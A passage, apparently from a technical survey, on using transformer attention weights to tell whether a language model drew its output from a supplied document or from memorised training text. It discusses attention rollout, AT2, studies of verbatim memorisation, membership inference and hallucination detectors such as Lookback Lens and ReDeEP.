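Averages and lookback ratios count only direct reading, so they miss what a head picks up from the document indirectly, through the question or the earlier output. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace these indirect routes. For each layer, the method averages the heads' weights into one matrix $W_\ell$, with one row for each reading position. It then mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information that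 stays in place in the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$A_\ell=\tfrac12 W_\ell+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Each row of $R$ sums to 1 and divides the credit for one position among the input tokens. Suppose a model has two layers. In layer 1, the question token gives 0.8 of its attention to a document token. In layer 2, the current token gives 0.9 of its attention to the question token. Mixing with the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.45. Their product, 0.18, is the document token's credit, even though the current token never attends to it directly.

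Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and ranked the words by how much this changed the prediction. In the last layer, rollout had a correlation of 0.71 with this ranking, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. The advantage was smaller elsewhere, and on a larger model that classified film reviews, both methods had correlations of about 0.1 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

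Neither model was a text generator, and in both, every token could attend to every other token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour the first tokens in a model where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. Suppose each later token gives half its attention to the first token in every layer, as can happen with a strong attention sink. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, so a quarter of the remaining credit moves to the first token at each layer. After 32 layers, all other tokens in the prompt and answer together hold $0.75^{32}$ of the credit, or about 0.01%.

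Rollout has performed poorly in tests on generative models. *AtMan* (2023) compared it with its own method, which suppresses the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. On a question-answering dataset, rollout scored 23.1 and AtMan scored 73.7 for mean average precision, which measures how highly a method ranks the relevant words. O'Neill and colleagues tried a version of rollout and found that the credit converged on a few pieces of the input.

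Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, give a mathematical account of this convergence. They measure how different the rows of the rollout matrix are by

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

which is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when some two rows have nothing in common. When $\kappa$ is small, every output position divides its credit among the input tokens in nearly the same way. In the models that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age from blood and clinical measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. If the same happens in a language model, a sentence from the document and a sentence from memory will get nearly the same score. Rollout is therefore a poor choice for this purpose, despite being the most complete of the simple methods in principle.

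### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied older recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word, and the effect of leaving the word out. On film reviews, the average rank correlations were 0.37 with the gradient and 0.3 with leaving words out. On one set of newsgroup posts, they were between 0.05 and 0.14.

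Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same prediction. For one scathing review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but the network gave the film the same very low score with weights that emphasised "was". They concluded that it is misleading to present the emphasised words as the reason for a prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace that an explanation can be valid even if others exist. Jain and Wallace had also changed the weights separately for each text without changing the parts of the network that produce them, so they had not shown that a trained model would use such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train whole models that gave the same predictions with different attention weights, but these weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and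 Wallace's had.

Next, they used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered. On three of the six datasets, the full model did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones, so changing the weights there could provide little evidence either way.

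The first experiment by Jain and Wallace matters more for estimating context sensitivity than the search for alternative weights, because an estimate has to predict what happens when the text is removed but does not have to be the only possible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that experiment convincing. Jain and Wallace suspected that the weights failed because the network had already mixed information from many words into each position. In a network that only averaged the words, the correlation between the weights and the gradient on film reviews was about 0.65. Transformers mix information in every layer, so there is reason to expect the same problem.

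Attention weights can also mislead because they do not reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha f(x)\|$, where $f(x)$ is the vector that the head computes from the token. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. The difference is especially important for sinks, whose value vectors tend to be short. These lengths are a better measure of what a head moves, but they do not show what later layers do with it.

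Attention weights also cannot distinguish between candidate tokens, because the model computes the weights before it picks the next token. Suppose the report misprints a year as 1987, the model has memorised 1980, and both years are likely. If the program draws the year at random, that token's attention score is the same for either year. The log-probability difference can distinguish between them, because removing the report makes 1987 less likely and 1980 more likely.

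*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention when other methods, such as those based on gradients, are designed to measure the importance of the input. The best reason is that gradients require a backward pass through the model, which takes considerable time and memory. But an estimate from attention must still be accurate enough to be useful, and plain averages of attention weights are accurate for only some models.

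### Fitting the heads to ablation effects

AT2 (Attribution with Attention), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in April 2025, learns how much to rely on each head. For a source $s$, such as a sentence of the document, it adds up each head's attention to the tokens of $s$ and averages the result over the output tokens of the passage:

$$a_{\ell h}(s)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\sum_{i\in s}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{t,i}$$

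The score of the source is a weighted sum over the heads, with one learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each:

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficients come from random ablations like ContextCite's, but these hide single tokens instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples and 32 ablations of each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. Training starts with equal coefficients, which amounts to plain averaging, then adjusts them to maximise the correlation between the total score of the tokens left visible and the log-odds of the generated sentence. The *AT2* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, links to ready-made coefficients for a few popular open models.

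The evaluation of AT2 covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets, one of news summaries and three of questions. The metrics were the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 did better than plain averaging and a gradient method on both models, and it roughly matched ContextCite's approach. The gain was clearest on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did poorly. In the field-goal example, averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word, while AT2 picked out words related to the answer. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a user does not need to retrain AT2 for each kind of document.

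Scoring an answer with AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass. ContextCite needs 32 forward passes per answer, so AT2 uses less compute overall, including training, after roughly 2,000 answers. *AttnTrace* (2025) also uses attention weights to find the texts responsible for an output, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and reports clearly better results than earlier methods.

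These results concern which parts of a document matter most. Detecting recall also requires an estimate of how much the whole document matters, which AT2 is not trained to produce. Its training measures fit by the Pearson correlation, calculated separately for each example, and this stays the same if all the scores in an example are multiplied by a positive number or if a constant is added to their totals. The table shows two invented passages, each with two sources.

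| Sources kept | Total AT2 score, either passage | Log-odds of passage 1 | Log-odds of passage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 1 | 3.05 |
| A | 0.3 | −1 | 3.03 |
| B | 0.2 | −2 | 3.02 |
| Neither | 0 | −4 | 3.00 |

Both passages have a correlation of 1 and a total score of 0.5. But removing the document lowers the probability of passage 1 from 73% to 2%, while the probability of passage 2 stays at about 95%, so passage 2 is the one that might come from memory. The constant term, which does not affect the correlation, is the log-odds of the passage without any document. It is the most direct evidence of what the model could have written from memory.

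AT2 applies the same coefficients to every passage, so it cannot set a separate scale for each one. If the useful heads attend less to the document when the model relies on memory, the total score will also fall and may be a fair guide to the model's dependence on the document. But the training does not reward this, and neither evaluation measure tests it, because the linear datamodeling score ignores scale and the top-5 drop uses the scores only to choose which sources to remove. Summed AT2 scores are therefore not comparable between passages unless someone first checks them against measured context sensitivity. It would be more direct to fit the head coefficients to the log-probability difference, which needs only one pass without the document for each training passage.

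AT2 probably also inherits a limit of ablation, which gives low scores to sources whose content the model already knows. Changing what a model knows can also change the ranking of the sources. Trinh and colleagues used four existing attribution methods to compare a model's rankings before and after further training. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They did not test AT2, but their result is a reason to refit its coefficients after fine-tuning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that a sum over heads cannot represent interactions between sources, such as two sentences that matter only together.

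### Access to the weights

The attention weights may not be available even when the user controls the model. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute them in small blocks and never store the full matrix. A program can recompute the weights it needs from each layer's saved vectors, and the running time given above for AT2 includes this step. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that storing the full weights instead would take about 10 to 50 gigabytes per request for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, which would reduce the number of users the same hardware can serve.

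Their company usually runs the prompt and finished answer through a separate, smaller model and reads the attention from that, typically using 10 to 15 layers. O'Neill and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between this substitute's attention patterns and those of the full model, although for regulatory reasons some customers need the weights of the model that wrote the text. Closed models return text but not attention weights, so these methods can be applied to them only through a substitute. The alternative, comparing the answer's wording with the document's, shows only how similar they are.

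A correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it appears that attention can detect recall, because the measures were compared with the average attention in the layers the doctors had preferred, not with the effect of removing text. Two of the three measures also compare how a sentence's attention is divided among the parts of the input, so they can miss a difference in the total, as can the rescaled attribution scores in the previous section.

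The substitute may also have memorised less than the model that wrote the answer, a problem that also affects ablation scores from a small model. If it hasn't memorised the smallpox date, it can predict "1980" only from the report, so its heads may attend strongly to the date on page three even when the large model wrote it from memory.

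## What attention looks like when a model recites training text

Attention can reveal recitation only if models attend differently when they recite training text than when they use a supplied document. Researchers have studied recitation in open models with public training data, usually by giving a model the opening of a training passage and examining how it continues. These experiments show what recitation depends on, but the prompts rarely include a supplied document, so they don't show whether attention to one falls when a model recites.

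### Cue words

The first results came from small models. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues looked for the words that trigger recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, which was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code. They found 442 passages where the model, given a 50-token opening, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then replaced each token in the opening, one at a time, with a random one. Often a few distinctive words mattered far more than the rest. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, reduced the exact match from 50 tokens to 5.

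On average, though, replacing one token disrupted recited passages less than it disrupted other text. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that ordinary text has many continuations of similar probability, so a small change can easily make the model switch from one to another.

One attention head, head 2 in layer 1, seemed especially involved. As the model was about to write its first new token, this head attended mainly to rare words such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in that layer attended more to punctuation and common words. The head's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with word frequency. Stoehr and colleagues hypothesise that the model identifies a passage by its rare words and uses them to look up the rest.

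Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested which words of a recited passage depend on its opening. They continued training a model from Pythia, a family of open models also trained on the Pile, and inserted new passages at regular intervals. As the model recited one of these passages, they replaced the vector for one token of the opening in one layer with a vector from random text, then checked whether the next word changed. They repeated this for every token of the opening in every layer.

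Only some of the recited words depended on the opening, and their share fell as the recitation went on. The other words often depended on nearby grammar, such as a closing bracket on its opening bracket or an object on its verb. Huang and colleagues show both kinds of word in the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The test changed one token at a time, so it would miss a word that either of two cue words could trigger, and may understate how much depends on the opening.

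They also trained a twin model on the same data without the inserted passages. The twin correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the first model recited. A recited passage therefore includes both tokens that the model had to memorise and tokens that a similar model could guess.

The cue does not have to match the training text exactly. Pythia 6.9B sometimes recited a passage even after Huang and colleagues replaced a word in the opening with a synonym or a name of the same kind. So in an ablation, replacing a document with a paraphrase or a text on the same subject may leave the cue in place.

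In another experiment, Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads during training, and the model still learned to recite new passages. Recitation can therefore use attention patterns that the model had already learned for ordinary text, so some recitation may have no recognisable attention signature of its own.

### Recalled and guessed passages

Dentan and colleagues nevertheless found that attention differs between kinds of memorised text. They gave three Pythia models, of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, 64-token passages from the training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model could complete its second half from its first. For each passage, every head produces a 64-by-64 grid of attention weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to. The researchers merged the grids in each layer into one by taking the highest or the average weight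 in each cell, which reduced the largest model's 1,440 grids to 36.

They then trained convolutional neural networks, a type of image classifier, on 4,000 passages per class to sort passages by their grids. These networks can recognise a pattern anywhere in the grid, which is useful because the same phrase may come early or late in a passage. If a way of classifying memorised text reflects real differences in how attention works, the networks should learn it easily.

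Dentan and colleagues compared 54 classification schemes by the F1 score of the class the networks recognised worst. An older scheme had four classes: text that is not memorised, text with more than five copies in the training data, text that follows a template such as a number sequence, and all other memorised text. The best scheme had three: not memorised, guessed and recalled. A memorised passage is "guessed" if its first half largely determines its second, either because it follows a template or because the halves share enough wording. All other memorised passages are "recalled". The last column of the table rescales the scores so that chance performance is 0%.

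| Scheme | Classes | Lowest F1 of any class | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not memorised, guessed, recalled | 3 | 89.0% | 84% |
| Best scheme with four classes | 4 | 72.8% | 64% |
| Older scheme | 4 | 64.7% | 53% |

The older scheme did worst on memorised passages that had few copies and followed no template, which the networks often confused with the other memorised classes. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, but a passage with a thousand copies does not seem to produce a different kind of attention from one with fifty.

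Dentan and colleagues traced the classifications back to individual cells to find out which parts of the grids the networks relied on. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the evidence for guessed text was strongest around layer 6, where the grids had diagonal stripes. These stripes appear when successive tokens of the continuation attend to successive tokens of the opening, as in a repeated phrase. The evidence for recalled text was strongest in the last six layers, in the cells just below the main diagonal, which show each token's attention to the few tokens before it. The middle layers mattered most for recognising text that was not memorised.

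Dentan and colleagues use Huang and colleagues' results to explain the short-range attention. In their account, the opening triggers some of the words, and the last layers use the neighbouring words to fill the gaps. If this also holds when the prompt includes a document, recalled text should have a low lookback ratio in the last layers, because those layers attend to the model's own recent output. But a model may well do the same when completing any predictable phrase, so a low ratio could also come from general language skill.

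The 89% figure should be treated with some caution. Guessed passages are partly defined by repetition, which produces diagonal stripes whether or not the model has memorised the text, so some of the networks' success follows from the definition. Recalled and non-memorised passages are also different texts. Memorised text on the web includes many licences and standard notices, and the networks may have learned to recognise that kind of writing. A better test would compare attention on the same passages in two models, only one of which had trained on them, as in the twin-model design of Huang and colleagues.

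### Disagreement about layers and heads

The short-range pattern in the last layers fits an experiment by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*. In six GPT-Neo and Pythia models of 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, they bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, doing this in one of the last layers sharply reduced recitation but hardly changed scores on general tests of language and reasoning. Doing it in an early layer also stopped recitation, but only because the model could no longer write coherent text. The intervention had less effect on larger models.

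The fall in recitation may exaggerate the role of the last layers. An exact match fails at the first wrong token, so a small disturbance has a large effect. If bypassing a layer left each token with a 98% chance of being right, only 36% of 50-token continuations would match exactly. The same disturbance would barely change scores on a multiple-choice test.

Stoehr and colleagues found their most striking attention head near the bottom of the model. Dentan and colleagues attribute this to the choice of passages, 54% of which they found were computer code. Code's strict syntax makes it similar to guessed text, for which the model relies on low layers.

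*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that explanation. The researchers excluded code and repetitive passages but still found that memorisation in Pythia models depended heavily on the lower layers. When they set the weights of one head in the first layer of Pythia-1B to zero, only six of 64 memorised passages remained extractable. The damage to other text was moderate, with the probability of the correct next token falling by about a fifth on average.

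These results are compatible if low layers help to recognise the opening and high layers help to produce the continuation. The studies also measure different things. Eichin and colleagues looked at which weights matter for recitation, whereas Dentan and colleagues looked at which attention patterns distinguish recalled text from other text. A layer can be essential for recitation even if its attention patterns are similar for recalled text and other text.

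Eichin and colleagues tried the same intervention on larger Pythia models, from 1.4 billion parameters upward, and found no single head with a comparable effect. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose one set of heads using Wikipedia text and another using a word-prediction test, and removing either set greatly reduced recitation. These results are another reason for a detector to combine many heads.

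### Sharper attention and greater confidence

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also compared attention on passages a model could recite with attention on passages it could not. They counted how often a head gave more than 0.95 of its attention to a single token. They also measured entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads widely. Their third measure was the margin between the model's scores for the two most likely next tokens, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

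| Measure | Pythia-2.8B, recited | Pythia-2.8B, other | GPT-2-XL, recited | GPT-2-XL, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with over 0.95 on one token, in millions | 22.9 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 23.0 |
| Average entropy per head | 2.08 | 2.21 | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Average margin between the top two tokens | 8.79 | 2.01 | 7.68 | 2.02 |

In Pythia-2.8B, attention heads focused almost entirely on one token 1.4 times as often in recited text as in other text. In GPT-2-XL, they did so 1.8 times as often. More of these heads also focused on the same token in recited text. Average entropy differed only slightly, so averaging over all heads would hide most of the effect.

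The margins differed much more. A margin of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the next one, compared with 7.5 times for a margin of 2.01. Removing the heads that the model did not need for ordinary text roughly halved the margins for recited text and reduced the other margins only slightly.

This evidence is correlational, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge. They did not compare recited passages with other equally predictable passages, so the sharp attention may be a sign of predictable text in general. Copying from a supplied document should also produce high confidence and sharp attention, but the attention would go to the document. The count of sharply focused heads also includes those that put almost all their attention on a sink. To detect recall, a program has to record where the attention goes as well as how concentrated it is.

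### Attention to text from the training data

Other researchers use attention for membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in the training data. This differs from detecting recall, since a model cannot recite most of its training data. Researchers usually feed a complete text through the model and classify the resulting attention.

Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *AttenMIA*, train a small neural network on two groups of features. One group measures how a head's attention grid differs from the grid of the head with the same number in the next layer. It includes the correlation between the grids, their distance, their KL divergence and the movement of the average position that each token attends to. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, this average position for token $i$ is

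$$c_i^{\ell,h}=\sum_j j\,A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$$

where $A_{ij}^{\ell,h}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. If a token divides its attention equally between positions 2 and 6, the average is 4. If it attends only to position 6 in the next layer, the average moves by 2.

The other group of features measures how attention changes when the text changes. Zaree and colleagues delete some tokens, replace some with unrelated ones, or put an unrelated passage in front. They then calculate the KL divergence between each head's attention before and after the change.

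The table gives results on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, averaged over five models of 7 to 66 billion parameters. The attention method uses the features that compare layers. The last two columns give the share of training texts that each method detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of the other texts. The best earlier method in the comparison used changes in the text's probability, not attention.

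| Passage length in tokens | AUC, AttenMIA | AUC, best earlier method | Detected, AttenMIA | Detected, best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 87% | 18% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 70% | 15% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 49% | 17% |

On MIMIR, a benchmark with several kinds of text, the features from altered texts averaged an AUC of 0.87 for Pythia-6.9B, ranging from 0.71 on general web pages to 1.00 on code and mathematics. High scores on such benchmarks can come from differences in date or subject between the two groups of texts, a problem covered in "What the accuracy figures were measured on".

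Zaree and colleagues deleted seven tokens from each WikiMIA passage and measured the change in attention in OPT-6.7B, another open model. Attention generally shifted more for training texts than for other texts, although they write the opposite at one point in the paper. This larger shift may be surprising because deleting a few words might seem to matter less if a model knows the text by heart. Zaree and colleagues explain that deletion turns a familiar text into an unfamiliar one.

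Concentrated attention may also explain part of this effect. Deleting a token that receives 0.9 of a head's attention makes the head redistribute almost all of its attention, while a head that gives every token 0.03 has little to redistribute after a deletion. This explanation would fit the importance of cue words, but the experiment deleted tokens at fixed positions and did not test whether they were cues.

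*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) combines attention with other internal signals in a method called memTrace. The attention features include entropy, the highest weight in each row, the weight on the preceding token and the average distance over which tokens attend. memTrace also uses changes in each token's vector from layer to layer and the model's confidence in its predictions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classifies the text from these features.

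Makhija and colleagues tested memTrace on six datasets and seven models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They report an average AUC of 0.85, but the individual results in their main table average 0.83. Average AUC by dataset ranged from 0.73 on GitHub code to 0.96 on book excerpts. Many of the GitHub texts outside the training data share long strings with texts inside it. When the researchers limited this overlap, the AUC on GitHub rose from 0.67–0.77 to 0.81–0.85 for the four Pythia models.

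As in the study by Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, some heads had more concentrated attention when the text was familiar. When Makhija and colleagues used one layer at a time, the middle layers gave the best results. Zaree and colleagues found useful signals in every layer of Pythia-1.4B and got their best results by combining them all. Both results are compatible with the role of the last layers in recalled text, because most of these training texts were probably not memorised.

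Makhija and colleagues also tested their classifier on training texts in which a program had replaced about 15% of the words. The classifier identified only 13% to 27% of these as training texts. Membership signals therefore seem to depend on nearly exact wording, so they would often miss a fact that the model reproduces in new words.

They can also give false alarms when the model copies from a supplied document that was in the training data. Neither AttenMIA nor memTrace measures how much a sentence depends on the document.

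### Separating the document from the rest of the prompt

Recited text still depends on the prompt, and can depend heavily on a few cue words in it. Suppose a prompt begins with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", followed by the full text of a lease and a request to finish the sentence at the top. The model continues with the novel's next words. The probabilities in the table are invented.

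| Prompt | Probability of the continuation | Sensitivity to the missing text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | — |
| Without the lease | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Without the opening words | 0.000001 | 13.7 |
| Without either | 0.0000001 | 16.0 |

If a program removed both the lease and the opening words, the continuation would appear to depend strongly on the context, and the program would miss a clear case of recitation. Removing only the lease would show almost no dependence. The opening words therefore belong in $Q$, not $C$, in the formula for context sensitivity.

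Attention scores need the same separation, because a head could give 0.70 of its attention to the prompt but only 0.05 to the lease. In a real conversation, the cue could also be in an earlier message or in hidden instructions from the software's developer, so these need their own labels, as the question does.

Recitation is harder to detect when the document contains the cue for it. Suppose a user supplies an essay about Jane Austen that quotes only the opening words of one of her sentences, and the model's summary gives the whole sentence. The sentence would be much less likely without the essay, so its context sensitivity is high, even though most of its wording came from the model's weights. Attention to the essay may also be high, because the heads attend to the quotation. A detector that looks only for low sensitivity would miss the memorised text.

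Attribution to individual sentences can help here. If nearly all the credit goes to the essay sentence that contains the quotation, a reader can check that sentence for the rest of the line. The rest isn't there, so the model cannot have copied it from that sentence. This check works well for exact wording but is less conclusive for facts, which a model may be able to infer from the document.

The model's own output can also trigger recitation. Once the model has written "It is a truth universally acknowledged", those words are enough to trigger the rest, even if the essay prompted the model to begin the quotation. The first few tokens may then have high context sensitivity and the later ones almost none. Scoring each token separately would show where the document stopped affecting the output.

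## Detectors that weigh use of the context against use of memory

Several detectors use attention to find contextual hallucinations, which are statements in a model's answer that the supplied document does not support. Researchers mark these statements in a set of answers and train a classifier to predict the marks from the model's internal signals. Many unsupported statements come from memory, so such a detector might also find recalled text. How often it does so depends on what the signals measure and which statements the researchers marked.

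### Lookback Lens

Much of this work builds on Lookback Lens, a logistic regression on lookback ratios that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024. Its input is the list $\bar v$ of the heads' average ratios for a passage, which has 1,024 numbers for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. From these, the program calculates the probability that the document supports the passage:

$$P(\text{supported}\mid\bar v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\bar v+b)}}$$

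Training sets the constant $b$ and the weights in $w$, one for each head. Suppose a model has two heads with weights of 4 and −3, and $b$ is 0. If the heads' ratios are 0.6 and 0.3, the weighted sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. If the ratios are 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33.

When a head has a negative weight, a passage is more likely to be supported if that head attends more to the model's own output. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep an answer consistent with itself, while heads with positive weights tie it to the document. They also trained detectors with only 100 heads on answers to questions and tested them on summaries. The AUC was 0.83 with the 100 heads whose weights were largest in magnitude, but 0.75 with the 100 whose weights were most positive. A plain average over all heads would therefore cancel out some of the useful information.

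To get labelled examples, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported passages. They told it to ignore outside knowledge and count any information missing from the document as false. It found errors in half of the summaries and about a third of the answers. Human reviewers agreed with its judgement on 97% of 70 summaries and 94% of 50 answers.

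The table gives AUCs for Lookback Lens and for a classifier that uses the hidden states (residual stream vectors) from layer 28 of 32.

| Detector | Trained on | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | 8-token windows, same task | 8-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Answers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
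| Hidden states | Answers | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Hidden states | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

For the marked passages, the program is given the start and end of each unsupported passage. Users wouldn't have this information in practice, so Chuang and colleagues also tested windows of eight tokens, counting a window as unsupported if it overlapped a marked passage. The AUC of 0.66 is the most realistic figure for using the detector on a new kind of task, and it is not much better than guessing. The hidden-state classifier did very well on windows from the task it was trained on but poorly on windows from the other task, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

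Even a weak score can help in choosing between alternatives. Chuang and colleagues had the model write summaries eight tokens at a time, generating eight candidates at each step and keeping the one with the best score. This raised the share of summaries without errors from 49.0% to 58.6% on a set of news articles from a different source.

They also applied the detector to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads, without retraining the classifier. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On marked passages in answers to questions, the transferred classifier had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for one trained on the larger model. When the task changed as well, the AUCs were 0.74 and 0.78 in the two directions, compared with 0.84 in both when only the task changed.

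### ReDeEP's two scores

The lookback ratio includes no measure of memory. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) adds one, giving each token a score for use of the document and another for the contribution of the model's weights.

**External context score.** For each head, the program finds the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from it, a set $I$. It averages the last-layer vectors of these tokens and calculates the cosine similarity between that average, $e$, and the last-layer vector of the current token, $x_n$:

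$$E_n^{\ell,h}=\frac{e\cdot x_n}{\|e\|\,\|x_n\|},\qquad e=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I}x_j$$

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $e$ is (3, 4), a token with the vector (4, 3) scores 0.96 and one with the vector (4, −3) scores 0. Attention only selects the document tokens for the comparison. The score measures resemblance, so it can be high for a date that the model wrote from memory if the document contains the same date.

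**Parametric knowledge score.** This score relies on the view that feed-forward networks store knowledge. The program takes the residual stream just before and just after the feed-forward network in a layer. It converts both into next-token probabilities with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, $q$ before the network and $q'$ after it:

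$$P_n^{\ell}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q'\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(q+q')$$

Suppose the vaccination report has the misprint "1987". Before the feed-forward network, the probabilities are 0.6 for "1987" and 0.4 for "1980"; after it, they are 0.2 and 0.8. The network has moved the prediction towards the remembered year, and the score is 0.086. The score would be the same if the network had moved the probabilities from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.4, in favour of the document. It measures the size of the change, whatever its direction or cause, so a change due to grammar counts too.

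ReDeEP combines the two scores as

$$H_n=\alpha\sum_{\ell\in F}P_n^{\ell}-\beta\sum_{(\ell,h)\in A}E_n^{\ell,h}$$

where $F$ is a set of layers and $A$ a set of heads. The average of $H_n$ over the tokens is the score for the answer, and a high score suggests an unsupported statement. Sun and colleagues choose the layers whose knowledge scores correlate most with errors, which tend to be late ones. They choose heads that tend to copy, meaning that the head's output makes the tokens it attends to more likely. The number of layers and heads and the value of $\beta$ depend on the model and the dataset. In the token-level tests on one dataset, they used between one and three heads, 10 to 30 layers, an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.2 to 0.6.

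A faster version of ReDeEP divides the document and the answer into chunks. For each answer chunk, it finds the document chunk with the highest average attention, then compares the two using a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that reflect their meaning. This version therefore depends even more on how similar the two chunks are.

### Results on supplied documents

Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on two datasets. RAGTruth contains answers to questions, news summaries and texts written from structured data, in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Dolly (AC) contains summaries, answers to questions and information extracted from accurate documents. The table gives AUCs for ReDeEP and for the best of 13 earlier methods in each case.

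| Model | RAGTruth, by token | RAGTruth, by chunk | RAGTruth, best earlier | Dolly, by token | Dolly, by chunk | Dolly, best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The better version improved on earlier methods by a small amount on RAGTruth, 0.02 to 0.04. The improvement reached 0.12 on Dolly, but only with chunks. The earlier methods included classifiers on hidden states and language models that check an answer against the document, but not Lookback Lens.

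Most of the token-level performance on RAGTruth came from the context score. Alone, it had AUCs of 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73 for the three models, in the order of the table, and adding the knowledge score raised these by 0.01 to 0.02. The knowledge score alone had AUCs of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.61. Adding it helped more in the version with chunks, where it raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.10.

Performance also varies by task. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports token-level F1 scores for the same three models of 77% to 94% on texts written from data, but only 37% to 38% on summaries. The high scores are less impressive than they look, because F1 is easier to raise where errors are common. In *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), one detector had an F1 of 78% on texts written from data even though its AUC was 0.49, no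 better than guessing.

### Information that the model attends to and then loses

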